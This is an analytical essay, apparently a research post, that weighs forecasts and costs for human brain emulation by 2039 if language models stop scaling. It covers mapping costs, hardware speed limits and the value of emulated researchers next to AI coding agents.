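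In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. This follows almost directly from the other dates, since anyone who expects AGI within ten years and accepts Schons's dates for emulation has to conclude that emulation will come second.

AGI might shorten the wait for brain emulation, because it could take over the programming, data analysis and design of experiments. But people would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain, which would probably take more than a year even with nearly unlimited money. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 forecasters put the chance at 1.5%.

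The play-money market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is the closest to a forecast of emulation if AI progress stalled. A handful of traders put the chance at 38%. The estimate is weak evidence because so few people took part, and the deadline is 13 years later than 2039. One commenter, who has published research on emulation, wrote that they had become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before AGI.

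### The case for the 2030s

Few people argue that a human brain will be emulated in the 2030s. One who does is Wissner-Gross of Eon Systems, who forecast in March 2026 that "mind migration" was 5 to 10 years away. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, by early 2028.

Part of his reasoning concerns AI in general. According to TBPN Digest, he believes AGI arrived in 2020 with the language model GPT-3 and that AI systems are already improving themselves. He also criticises startups for betting against the growth of AI. If his date depends on that growth, it does not support the claim that, even if language models stopped improving, emulation could arrive by the late 2030s.

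Eon's *Upload the Human*, apparently a draft home page hosted outside the company's domain, gives more specific grounds. It describes an AI system that predicts neurons' firing from their anatomy with 70% accuracy, and calls the remaining gap "a data problem, not a science problem". It also compares emulation with genome sequencing, whose cost fell from $100 million to $100 per genome. The page forecasts the first human uploads in "Year 2", each costing $7 million and taking four months.

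The argument has some merit, because mapping costs have fallen steeply and many researchers want more data on how structure relates to activity. The page gives Eon's scanning rate as one cubic millimetre a month. To scan a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain in two years, the company would need to work about 21 times faster, which it could do by adding microscopes.

The numbers for a human brain are far less plausible. Scanning 1.2 million cubic millimetres in four months would require 300,000 times Eon's present rate. The lowest estimate of the microscopes' cost, spread over five years of use, is about $800 million per brain, more than 100 times the price on the page. Genome sequencing took more than 20 years to become a million times cheaper, and it did not require a working model of what the genome does.

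To meet its mouse target, Eon would also have to build a working model from the scan and show that it acts like a mouse. Gizmodo called the two-year timeline ambitious, "to put it mildly". Eon lists Sandberg as an adviser, but that does not mean he endorses its dates, and his own model gave a very low chance of a human emulation before 2040.

### Different dates for different achievements

Forecasts of when a worm will be emulated can depend heavily on how success is defined. Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021) lists two related forecasts. In one, 115 people gave a 33% chance that someone will upload a worm "to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists" before 2030. In the other, ten people gave a median estimate of 2063 for when a digital worm would reproduce the animal's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy.

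The human forecasts differ in the same way:

| Forecast | Grade of emulation | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross | Personal | 2031 to 2036 | None given |
| Schons | Generic | Late 2040s | Up to 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | Personal | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Personal | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10% and 90%) |
| Metaculus | Unclear | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
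| Allen Institute | Unclear | "A few decades" | None given |

None of these forecasters gives a separate date for a frozen generic emulation, the easiest grade, though Schons comes closest. He counts plasticity as essential, so in principle he is forecasting an emulation that learns. But the work he describes is mainly recording activity, mapping wiring and building models. He mentions studies of plasticity without estimating how long it would take to find the update rules. His date is therefore easier to defend for a frozen emulation than for one that learns.

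Sandberg defined emulation as a one-to-one model of a scanned brain, and the neuroscientists' forecasts were for a copy indistinguishable from its original. Both definitions fit a personal emulation, so it makes sense that Sandberg and the neuroscientists gave later dates than Schons. The later dates are the relevant ones for an emulated AI researcher.

A personal emulation also depends on reading memories from dead tissue, and nobody has done this for a memory of any complexity. Carboncopies describes a planned $100,000 grand prize for the first real demonstration and smaller awards for promising papers.

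Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Wissner-Gross, Sandberg and the surveyed neuroscientists all describe something like a personal emulation, yet their central dates span about 90 years. They disagree about how hard the biology is and how quickly the technology will improve.

### The Blue Brain and Human Brain projects

The best-known forecast of a human brain model has already failed. At a TED conference in Oxford in 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said his field could build a model of the human brain within ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with an IBM supercomputer and money mostly from the Swiss government.

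Blue Brain published its main result in 2015, a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The neurons were detailed, but an algorithm generated their 37 million synapses, based partly on where the cells' branches came close together. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons. The project ended in December 2024 without having emulated any animal's brain.

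Markram also led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission selected in 2013 as a ten-year project worth about €1 billion. He presented it as a way to simulate a whole human brain within the decade. In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and hundreds more signed later. In 2015, the project removed Markram and two colleagues from its leadership and focused more on building shared tools.

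The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a three-dimensional atlas of more than 200 brain areas, a platform called EBRAINS for sharing data and computing power, and models that help doctors plan epilepsy surgery. These are useful results, but the project did not produce the simulation Markram had described.

Markram's forecast failed only partly because of a shortage of computing power. Supercomputers can now run networks as large as a human brain, but nobody has the data needed to make such a network a copy of a brain. A forecast based mainly on faster computers would repeat Markram's mistake. Schons avoids it by starting with small animals and putting most of the early money into data.

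Wissner-Gross's forecast looks more like Markram's, since both men promised results within about ten years while leading projects that needed money. Markram's failure is a reason to give little weight to a founder's date until the company has met an earlier target, though it does not prove Wissner-Gross wrong. A mouse emulation by March 2028 would be a strong reason to give his forecast more weight.

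Forecasts for simulating the worm *C. elegans* have also been too optimistic. In 2011, David Dalrymple, who was then working on such a simulation, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020, and it remains open in late 2026. However, Sandberg noted that if neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress.

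### Where forecasters were too pessimistic

Brain mapping has a better record. In 1979, Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said it was impossible to get an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue along with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS consortium has since done much of this in a mouse.

Cost estimates have also fallen faster than expected. In 2023, Schons thought emulation was absurd, partly because Wellcome had estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost billions of dollars. By early 2026, he estimated that a first mouse brain map would cost in the low hundreds of millions, assuming that software would soon do nearly all the proofreading. On Metaculus, 27 users gave a 58% chance that someone will publish an exascale brain map by June 2031. Such a map would cover roughly a whole mouse brain if "exascale" means about an exabyte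 of images.

But mapping forecasts can also be too optimistic. In a 1989 report, Merkle expected a complete map of the human brain within a few decades, but 37 years later the largest complete brain map is still a fruit fly's. Wellcome estimated in 2023 that a mouse brain map was 10 to 15 years away, and the McGovern Institute gave the same range in 2026, so the expected wait has not shortened.

The best reason to expect an earlier date is that forecasters have badly underestimated AI. In 2021, a group of forecasters expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind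 reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The same kind of progress should help emulation where the work is mostly software, most clearly in tracing neurons. Schons accepts that AI will greatly speed up some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent stages. Many of those stages involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can go.

The record therefore supports moving up the expected date of a mouse wiring map more than that of a working human emulation. Mapping has clear metrics, such as cost per neuron, that better software directly improves. A working model also requires measurements researchers do not yet know how to make. If language models stopped scaling, there would be less reason to expect AI to beat the forecasts again.

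## Whether 2039 is reachable if language models stop scaling

The claim that emulation could arrive by 2039 even if language models stop scaling depends on what "stop scaling" means. It could mean that developers stop increasing the computing power they use to train models, or that the models' abilities stay at their late 2026 level. Models could still improve without more computing power, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount.

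### What "stop scaling" could mean

Better algorithms account for much of the recent progress in language models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress. The strongest Claude models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

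Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. They then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems and being helpful. As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the loss does not depend on this second stage. A model's abilities can therefore improve while the loss stays flat. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities.

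Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects that progress could even speed up without much larger training runs, as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). But a freeze on computing power would also somewhat slow progress in algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a run 100,000 times larger. If runs stopped growing, developers would lose the extra gains that larger runs would have brought.

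Neither kind of stop has happened. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithmic measure OpenAI uses has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, by about 0.156 a year compared with 0.022 before. The models' abilities have also improved faster, though the acceleration was less sharp. The best score on a widely used index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

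Developers could also stop scaling on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to support a proposal that companies agree on limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They think it would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure. It would also let reinforcement learning continue.

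If language models stopped improving, emulation researchers would have to work with roughly the AI tools of late 2026 until 2039. That would make emulation by 2039 harder to achieve than if only training runs stopped growing, because the tools would then keep getting better.

### The brain as a fallback

The case for emulation as a fallback starts with the human brain, a physical object that can do science on about 20 watts. General intelligence is therefore physically possible, whether or not language models ever reach it. Copying a brain also seems to require no theory of intelligence, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read.

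The economist Robin Hanson sets out the argument in his book *Age of Em*, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Hanson reasons that evolution designed the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the rest of the cell. He says this is why artificial ears and eyes work. Brain cells are small and made of ordinary chemicals, so researchers should eventually understand how each kind transforms signals. A brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so emulating the cells would emulate the brain.

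This is a good argument that emulation is possible. But Hanson expects the necessary understanding of cells "within a millennium at the most", so the argument doesn't show that emulation is possible in the next 13 years.

Koene's case for starting now builds on Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of "effective" computing power, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected it to grow about ten-billion-fold over the 2020s, compared with 10- to 30-fold in a decade of ordinary chip progress at its best. By the end of the decade, a single training cluster would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, at roughly 2% a year.

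Koene argues that if AI still could not do a researcher's job at that point, scaling further would probably cost more than hiring researchers. He wants developers to look for new ideas in whole brains, because studying the visual cortex or the hippocampus alone would not show how the brain's algorithms work together. He also wants models built from scans of particular brains, so that researchers can follow, from beginning to end, one thought that depends on something the animal learned.

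The forecast of a slowdown looks less secure than it did in 2024. Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic progress to slow once companies had hired most of the available talent, though he called this the least certain part of the forecast. McCandlish now expects AI systems to do more of the algorithmic work. Even on Aschenbrenner's account, the slowdown would come only after the early 2030s. If investors waited until then to take emulation seriously as a hedge, less than ten years would remain before the end of 2039.

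Scott Alexander reaches a different conclusion about a stall in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He expects that if scaling hit a wall, AI companies would spend a few months trying out the alternative approaches they already have lying around, find one that worked, and carry on scaling. He estimates how long a new approach might take with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. His figures fit this form of the rule:

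chance of no new approach in the next *t* years = T / (T + t)

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago. The rule therefore gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. By the end of 2039, the rule gives a 59% chance of another advance as important as the transformer and a 45% chance of one as important as deep learning.

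Two past discoveries are weak evidence for a rule, and Alexander offers his only as a rough guide. He also doesn't discuss emulation. But his argument weakens the case for emulation as a fallback, because the stall would have to last until the emulation was finished. If a new approach ended the stall in 2033, a brain emulation finished in 2039 would be six years too late.

### Whether anyone can copy a brain without understanding it

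Byrnes doubts that copying a brain without understanding it would work at all. The result would be an enormous list of neurons, with their measured properties and connections, that nobody could interpret. He thinks the only realistic emulation would look like unusually complicated AI software, with learning algorithms that people could read and a huge table of numbers taken from one person's brain. To write it, researchers would have to work out the brain's learning algorithms, and somebody could then use those algorithms to build a brain-like AI without scanning anyone.

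Most of his essay describes brain circuits whose behaviour was hard to explain from their parts. During suckling, for example, certain neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes. Researchers took decades to explain this from the properties of the cells, even though they knew what they were trying to explain and could reach the neurons easily. The explanation involved chemicals leaking out of dendrites, which textbooks treat as a neuron's inputs.

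Another case is animals learning to avoid a food that made them sick hours after they ate it. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin within 15 to 30 minutes, and one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. Researchers who tested only how such a neuron responds to the previous few seconds of input would get results that made no sense, because its behaviour also depends on what the animal ate that morning. In a third case, the wiring of a circuit of about 30 neurons in the lobster's stomach is known, but decades of recording and modelling have not fully explained the circuit.

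These cases are relevant to how researchers would fix a failing model. If they know what a circuit is for, they can keep adjusting the model until it does that job. Otherwise, they can infer from a wrong output that something is missing, but not what.

The existing fly models give each side some support. Shiu and colleagues copied the wiring, tuned a single number and correctly predicted the effect of most of the cell types they tested, with no theory of how a fly thinks. That is close to what Hanson would expect. But the model of the fly's visual system worked because its builders knew that the circuit detects motion and could train the model to do so. Nobody can say that precisely what most circuits in the human cortex do, so Byrnes's objection is stronger for people than for flies.

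If he is right, emulation would come second even if language models stalled. He guesses that emulated people would exist without other brain-like AI for a couple of years at most. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar point about models of parts of the brain, which could contain something that makes human brains powerful without being able to speak or think.

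Byrnes and his opponents agree that the first step is to map a human brain's wiring. Byrnes considers this the hard, slow and expensive step.

### A schedule for the 13 years

The mapping and every step before and after it have to fit between December 2026 and December 2039. The table works backwards from the deadline. The dates for the fly and the mouse map are the most optimistic Schons gives, and the lengths of the later steps are assumptions chosen to make the end date possible.

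| Step | Dates | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish emulation that passes tests against living animals | 2027–2029 | Nothing |
| Mouse wiring map | 2027–2031 | Nothing |
| Mouse emulation that can learn | 2030–2033 | The fly or fish emulation and the mouse map |
| Building microscopes for a human brain | 2031–2033 | A microscope design that works on mice |
| Human scan and tracing | 2034–2036 | The mouse emulation |
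| Fitting the human model | 2037–2038 | Most of the traced wiring |
| Testing | 2039 | A running model |

Several of these steps overlap. One team can map a mouse while another records flies, and experiments on plasticity can run throughout. Software can trace the first slabs of a human brain while microscopes image the rest. Computers will keep improving in the meantime.

The mouse emulation and the human scan are the hardest steps to overlap. Scanning destroys the brain, so the team has to know beforehand which molecules to label and how finely to image the tissue, and a working mouse emulation is the best way to find out. A team in a hurry could scan the human brain first, but if it measured the wrong things, it would need another donor and another scan.

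A three-year scan also needs about 5,300 microscopes (16,000 microscope-years divided by three) of a type that nobody has built. Manufacturers probably make only a few hundred research instruments of a similar class each year. They would have to make about 1,800 of the new microscopes a year from 2031 to 2033, and a sponsor would have to order them before anyone knew whether the mouse emulation worked. With 16,000 microscopes the scan would take only one year, but manufacturers would have to make more than 5,000 a year.

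One year of testing is short for an emulation that learns, because errors in the update rules may take months to appear. If the program runs slowly, the year covers even less simulated time. The Digital Twin Brain took up to about 120 seconds to compute one second of activity, and at that speed a year of testing would cover only about three days of simulated activity.

The schedule leaves no room for delay. Schons gives 2029 to 2034 for the fly or fish, so a result in the middle of his range would push the human emulation into the early 2040s. His error bars for the mouse are larger, at up to ten extra years. The official American plans are also slower. BRAIN CONNECTS aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring map in place by 2033, the year the mouse emulation would have to be finished on this schedule.

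Experience with the zebrafish larva suggests that such work tends to be slow. Schons reports that researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one fish and then scan the same animal's brain. They had been working together for about five years, and proofreading was still unfinished when he wrote in early 2026.

Because the schedule has no slack, every step has to finish on time. Suppose the fly and mouse emulations, the human scan, the fitting and the testing each have a 70% chance of doing so. If these chances were independent, the chance of all five finishing on time would be 0.7⁵, or 17%. At 50% each, it would be 3%. The chances aren't independent, since a well-funded project with good methods would tend to do well at every step, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. But 70% is generous for a mouse emulation by 2033.

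The schedule also produces only a generic emulation. Emulating an expert would require reading that person's memories from preserved tissue, and the table allows no time for learning how to do that.

### How fast mapping costs would have to fall

Costs make the same point in another way. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 1986, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100. The time it took for the cost to halve is the number of years divided by the number of halvings:

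1986 to 2024: 38 / log₂(16,500 / 100) = 38 / 7.4 = 5.2 years

Schons calculates that a human map would cost about $1 billion if the price fell to $0.01 per neuron. If $100 is still the right figure at the end of 2026, reaching one cent by the end of 2039 requires:

13 / log₂(100 / 0.01) = 13 / 13.3 = about 1 year

The cost would therefore have to halve five times as often as it has since 1986. At the historical rate, it would reach one cent in the 2090s.

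With a larger budget, the cost wouldn't have to fall as far. The schedule above requires the scan and the tracing to be done by the end of 2036, so the last column shows how fast the cost would have to fall to reach each price by then.

| Budget for the human map | Price per neuron | Halvings needed | Time per halving, for 2039 | Time per halving, for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.01 | 13 | 12 months | 9 months |
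| $10 billion | $0.12 | 10 | 16 months | 12 months |
| $100 billion | $1.16 | 6 | 24 months | 19 months |

A halving every year is fast, but the cost of genome sequencing halved about 20 times in a little over 20 years. Mapping costs can also fall suddenly. PATHFINDER's reported saving in proofreading, a factor of about 80, equals more than six halvings of that part of the cost. One or two more savings of that size, together with much faster microscopes, would make it feasible to map a human brain for $10 billion.

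However, the $100 price is for neurons in small animals, and a human neuron takes more work. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's but 30 million times the volume, so there is about 50 times as much tissue to image per neuron. Tracing is harder too, since a large mouse neuron takes about 100 times as long to proofread as a fly neuron. Schons's price for rodents is about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone. From there, the cost would have to halve about every nine months to reach one cent by 2039.

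The average human neuron may be easier to map than these comparisons suggest, because four-fifths of a human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny. But their thin fibres still have to be imaged and traced. No one has measured the cost per neuron for a whole mammal's brain, so the starting point of the human trend is a guess.

### What a halt would change

Some of the tools for emulation do not depend on further scaling of language models. PATHFINDER is a specialised network, and laboratories could keep improving it with more examples. Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes rely on chemistry and genetics. Researchers could still use existing language models to write software and help analyse data.

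Schons's date in the late 2040s already allowed for rapid progress in AI. A freeze removes a possible reason to expect an earlier date, without speeding up the chemistry. The loss might seem small because Schons expects AI to give only limited help with handling tissue, which takes new staff years of practice to do well.

The bigger effect would be on funding, which could rise or fall. Spending on emulation is probably in the tens of millions of dollars a year, and Schons counts only a few hundred researchers in the field. BRAIN CONNECTS has a budget of $150 million over five years, or $30 million a year. AI companies spend hundreds of billions. If emulation receives $50 million a year, $100 billion of AI spending is 2,000 times as much.

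At the current $50 million a year, the field would spend $650 million by the end of 2039. Schons's cost estimates for emulating a fly or fish and a mouse add up to $1.1 billion, so current funding would not pay for a mouse emulation by the deadline, let alone a human one, which he expects to cost tens of billions. Spending $30 billion on the human emulation from 2034 through 2039 would take $5 billion a year, or 100 times today's level. The AI industry could afford that, since it is less than 2% of an AI budget of $300 billion a year.

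Whether the AI industry would fund brain emulation depends on why language models stopped improving. If investors decided that AI had failed to pay off, they would probably cut all research spending, including on brain emulation, which is more speculative and would take longer. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a 30% chance that language models and similar systems would not lead to AGI (*Will scaling work?*). He thought the path to AGI would then be much longer, and investors who agreed with him would have little reason to expect a return by 2039. An AI company with plenty of cash and no way to improve its models might instead try Koene's hedge of funding brain emulation.

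An agreed slowdown would have different effects, because the companies would keep their customers and their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on new abilities from 66% of its computing power to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Some of the freed chips could run brain models. But computing power doesn't limit emulation in the early 2030s, so a slowdown would help only if money also moved into microscopes to image tissue, recordings, and experiments on living animals.

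### With the help of very advanced AI

If scaling instead continues and produces AI far more capable than today's, an emulation would probably still take a year or more, because the laboratory work has to happen in order. Neurons grown for experiments on plasticity need one to three months to mature. Preparing a human brain for imaging takes several weeks, even if technicians process every piece at the same time. A careful team would also emulate at least one mouse first, and each round of scanning and testing might take two months. Together, these steps would take about six months if each one works at the first attempt and the project can spend around $10 billion on equipment. Failed attempts, or tests on monkeys, could easily double that.

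If this estimate is roughly right, unavoidable waiting accounts for about one of the 13 years in the schedule. Researchers would spend most of the rest working out what to measure, designing and building machines, finding out why experiments failed and raising money. More capable AI might speed up much of that work, even if Schons is right that today's systems cannot speed it up much. If language models stopped scaling, researchers would therefore lose the most plausible way to meet the 2039 deadline.

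## Emulated researchers: speed, number and cost

Suppose somebody does emulate a skilled AI researcher by 2039. The emulation would speed up AI research only if it added a useful amount of work at a price somebody would pay. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. The emulation can do the work that the original person did.
2. Operators can copy it, because it is a file, so one expert becomes many.
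3. Each copy can run faster than a living brain.
4. There are enough affordable chips to run many copies at once.
5. AI research goes faster when more researchers work on it.

Sandberg calls the second premise "copyable human capital". A company that wants a hundred more experts today has to find and train each one, but with emulations it would pay to train one and then copy it. He adds that spare computing power could go into either more copies or faster ones. Hanson's *Age of Em* describes an economy of such copies, typically running about a thousand times as fast as people.

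How many emulations could run at first depends on how cheap computing is when the first one arrives. Sandberg measures this by the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computing has had time to get cheaper, so the number is much higher. It is below 1,000 in most of these scenarios but reaches the billions in some. He compares the extreme cases to one he and Carl Shulman discussed in 2010, and says it is unclear how plausible they are.

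In his view, an emulation that costs about $1 million would be roughly competitive with a living worker. At 2026 prices, $1 million would rent the chips to run one emulation for about a day.

### How fast an emulation could run

The program calculates brain activity in steps of 100 microseconds. As in the supercomputer runs, every chip has to finish a step before any chip starts the next, because a chip that ran ahead would miss spikes meant for its neurons. To run *N* times faster than a biological brain, the chips must finish each step in 100/*N* microseconds.

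The earlier central estimate for an emulation that learns was 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is what it takes to hold the synapses in memory. Each chip then looks after 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron takes 345 operations per step:

4.3 × 10⁶ × 345 = 1.5 × 10⁹ operations

1.5 × 10⁹ ÷ (1.3 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 11 microseconds

| Speed | Time per step | What fits into it |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | The neurons' arithmetic, with 89 microseconds to spare |
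| 5 times real time | 20 microseconds | The neurons' arithmetic, with 9 microseconds for synapses and messages |
| 10 times real time | 10 microseconds | Less than the neurons' arithmetic |
| 100 times real time | 1 microsecond | About one message across the network and back |

This limits emulation to about five times real time. More chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic, but each hour of thought would cost about as much as before.

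Even five times real time is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the chips work at full speed and leaves out the time they need to fetch data. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the chip read and rewrite about 64 bytes. The 20,000-chip estimate includes roughly 97 trillion synapses, so at one spike per second each chip has to move 0.3 trillion bytes per second to run in real time. An H100 can move about 3 trillion, but only 10 to 30% of that when the data are scattered across its memory. These figures limit the emulation to between one and three times real time.

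The fastest published simulation of a human-scale network ran 65 times slower than real time. Reaching five times real time would take a 325-fold speedup, while also simulating more complicated neurons and working plasticity.

Special hardware could raise the maximum speed of an emulation. Neurons signal in milliseconds and transistors switch in less than a nanosecond, so no law of physics rules out a very fast emulation. Sandberg gives no fixed limit and says the limit depends on how well a brain's computation can be split among processors. Zanichelli and colleagues cite chips designed around spikes, such as IBM's TrueNorth from 2014, which holds a million neurons and 256 million synapses. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 660,000 chips, so a practical machine would need much denser ones.

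An emulation on ordinary chips most needs faster memory and faster links between chips, but both are improving more slowly than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. If those rates continued for 13 years, arithmetic would become about 1,300 times faster and the links about nine times faster.

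At Hanson's thousandfold speed, each step would last 0.1 microseconds, enough time for a signal to travel about 20 metres through optical fibre. Designers would have to make the machine very compact, or arrange the neurons so that only long axons cross it, since their signals take many steps to arrive anyway. Packing the chips together is difficult because 20,000 H100s give off about 14 megawatts of heat.

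### How many could run, and at what price

Forecasts based on chip production put the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. These figures measure arithmetic speed, so they would overstate the number of possible emulations if newer chips' arithmetic speed grew faster than their memory.

One per cent of 100 million chips is a million chips, enough for 50 emulations at 20,000 chips each. One per cent of the 2026 stock would run 20. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each emulation costs $40,000 an hour. The fair range for the number of chips, however, was 40,000 to 130,000, which makes each emulation more expensive:

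| Chips per emulation | Emulations on a million chips | Cost per hour | Cost per hour of thought at 5 times real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 40,000 | 25 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| 130,000 | 7 | $260,000 | $52,000 |

A senior researcher costs an employer perhaps $200 an hour. Even in the cheapest case, an hour of emulated thought costs 40 times as much when the emulation runs at top speed and 200 times as much when it runs in real time.

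An upper bound on the work comes from running 50 copies at five times real time around the clock. There are 168 hours in a week, so compared with people on a 40-hour week:

50 × 5 × 168 ÷ 40 = 1,050 people

The chips would cost about $17.5 billion a year. The same number of people at $200 an hour would cost about $440 million.

The copies probably could not work around the clock. Sleep affects how brains store memories, so an emulation that learns may have to sleep. Operators could replace a tired copy with a rested one from an earlier save, but the replacement would know nothing of the work done since that save. If the copies slept eight hours in every 24 of their own time, the upper bound would fall to 700 people. If they ran at real-time speed, it would be 140.

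### What the extra labour would add

Doubling the number of researchers usually does not double the pace of research. People duplicate each other's work, the best ideas may go first, and everyone waits for the same computers. A simple model captures this with an exponent λ (lambda) below 1:

pace = (number of researchers)^λ

Suppose that 5,000 people already do the relevant research and that λ is 0.5. Adding 1,050 multiplies the workforce by 1.21, and the pace by √1.21, or 1.10. Research would go 10% faster. Both inputs are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them:

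| Researchers already at work | Gain if λ = 0.3 | Gain if λ = 0.5 | Gain if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 43% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 5% | 7% |

The model treats every researcher as average, which understates what emulations could achieve, since operators would copy somebody exceptional. One person thinking five times as fast may also achieve more than five people, who have to spend time keeping each other informed. On the other hand, 50 copies of one person would tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Their experiments would also run no faster than anyone else's, so a week-long training run would feel like five weeks to an emulation at top speed.

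The chips are a further problem, because AI researchers want them for experiments. Suppose AI research uses a tenth of the world's stock, and the million chips for the emulations come out of that share. Research then has 10% less computing power for experiments. If the pace depends on computing power in the same way as on labour, with an exponent of 0.5:

at the upper bound: √1.21 × √0.9 = 1.04

at real time, with sleep: √1.028 × √0.9 = 0.96

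In the first case, the gain shrinks from 10% to 4%. In the second, the emulations slow research by 4%, because their chips would have contributed more by running experiments.

### The competition from AI agents

AI companies already have research labour that they can copy and run in parallel. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) contribute to the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase could come from researchers handing over different tasks.

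The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) shows that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An emulated expert could in principle do the work that people still do, so an emulation would be most valuable there.

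The price difference is very large, though. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay for 3.6 minutes of one emulation, which at top speed is 18 minutes of thought. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, enough for about 35 minutes of emulation. A three-hour task would cost $24,000 on an emulation at top speed, ten times what the median researcher used in a day. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a language model that needs 8 to 16 chips, or 200 copies of one that needs 100.

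By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was also using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, an organisation with 340 researchers gets about as many agent-hours as the 1,050 people in the upper bound would work. An agent-hour is usually worth less than an expert's hour, but the median OpenAI researcher said in a survey that they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents, according to EconoTimes.

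An emulation in 2039 would probably have to compete with AI agents more capable than those of 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If this continues, agents will take over much of the planning and judgement in that research long before anybody can scan a human brain.

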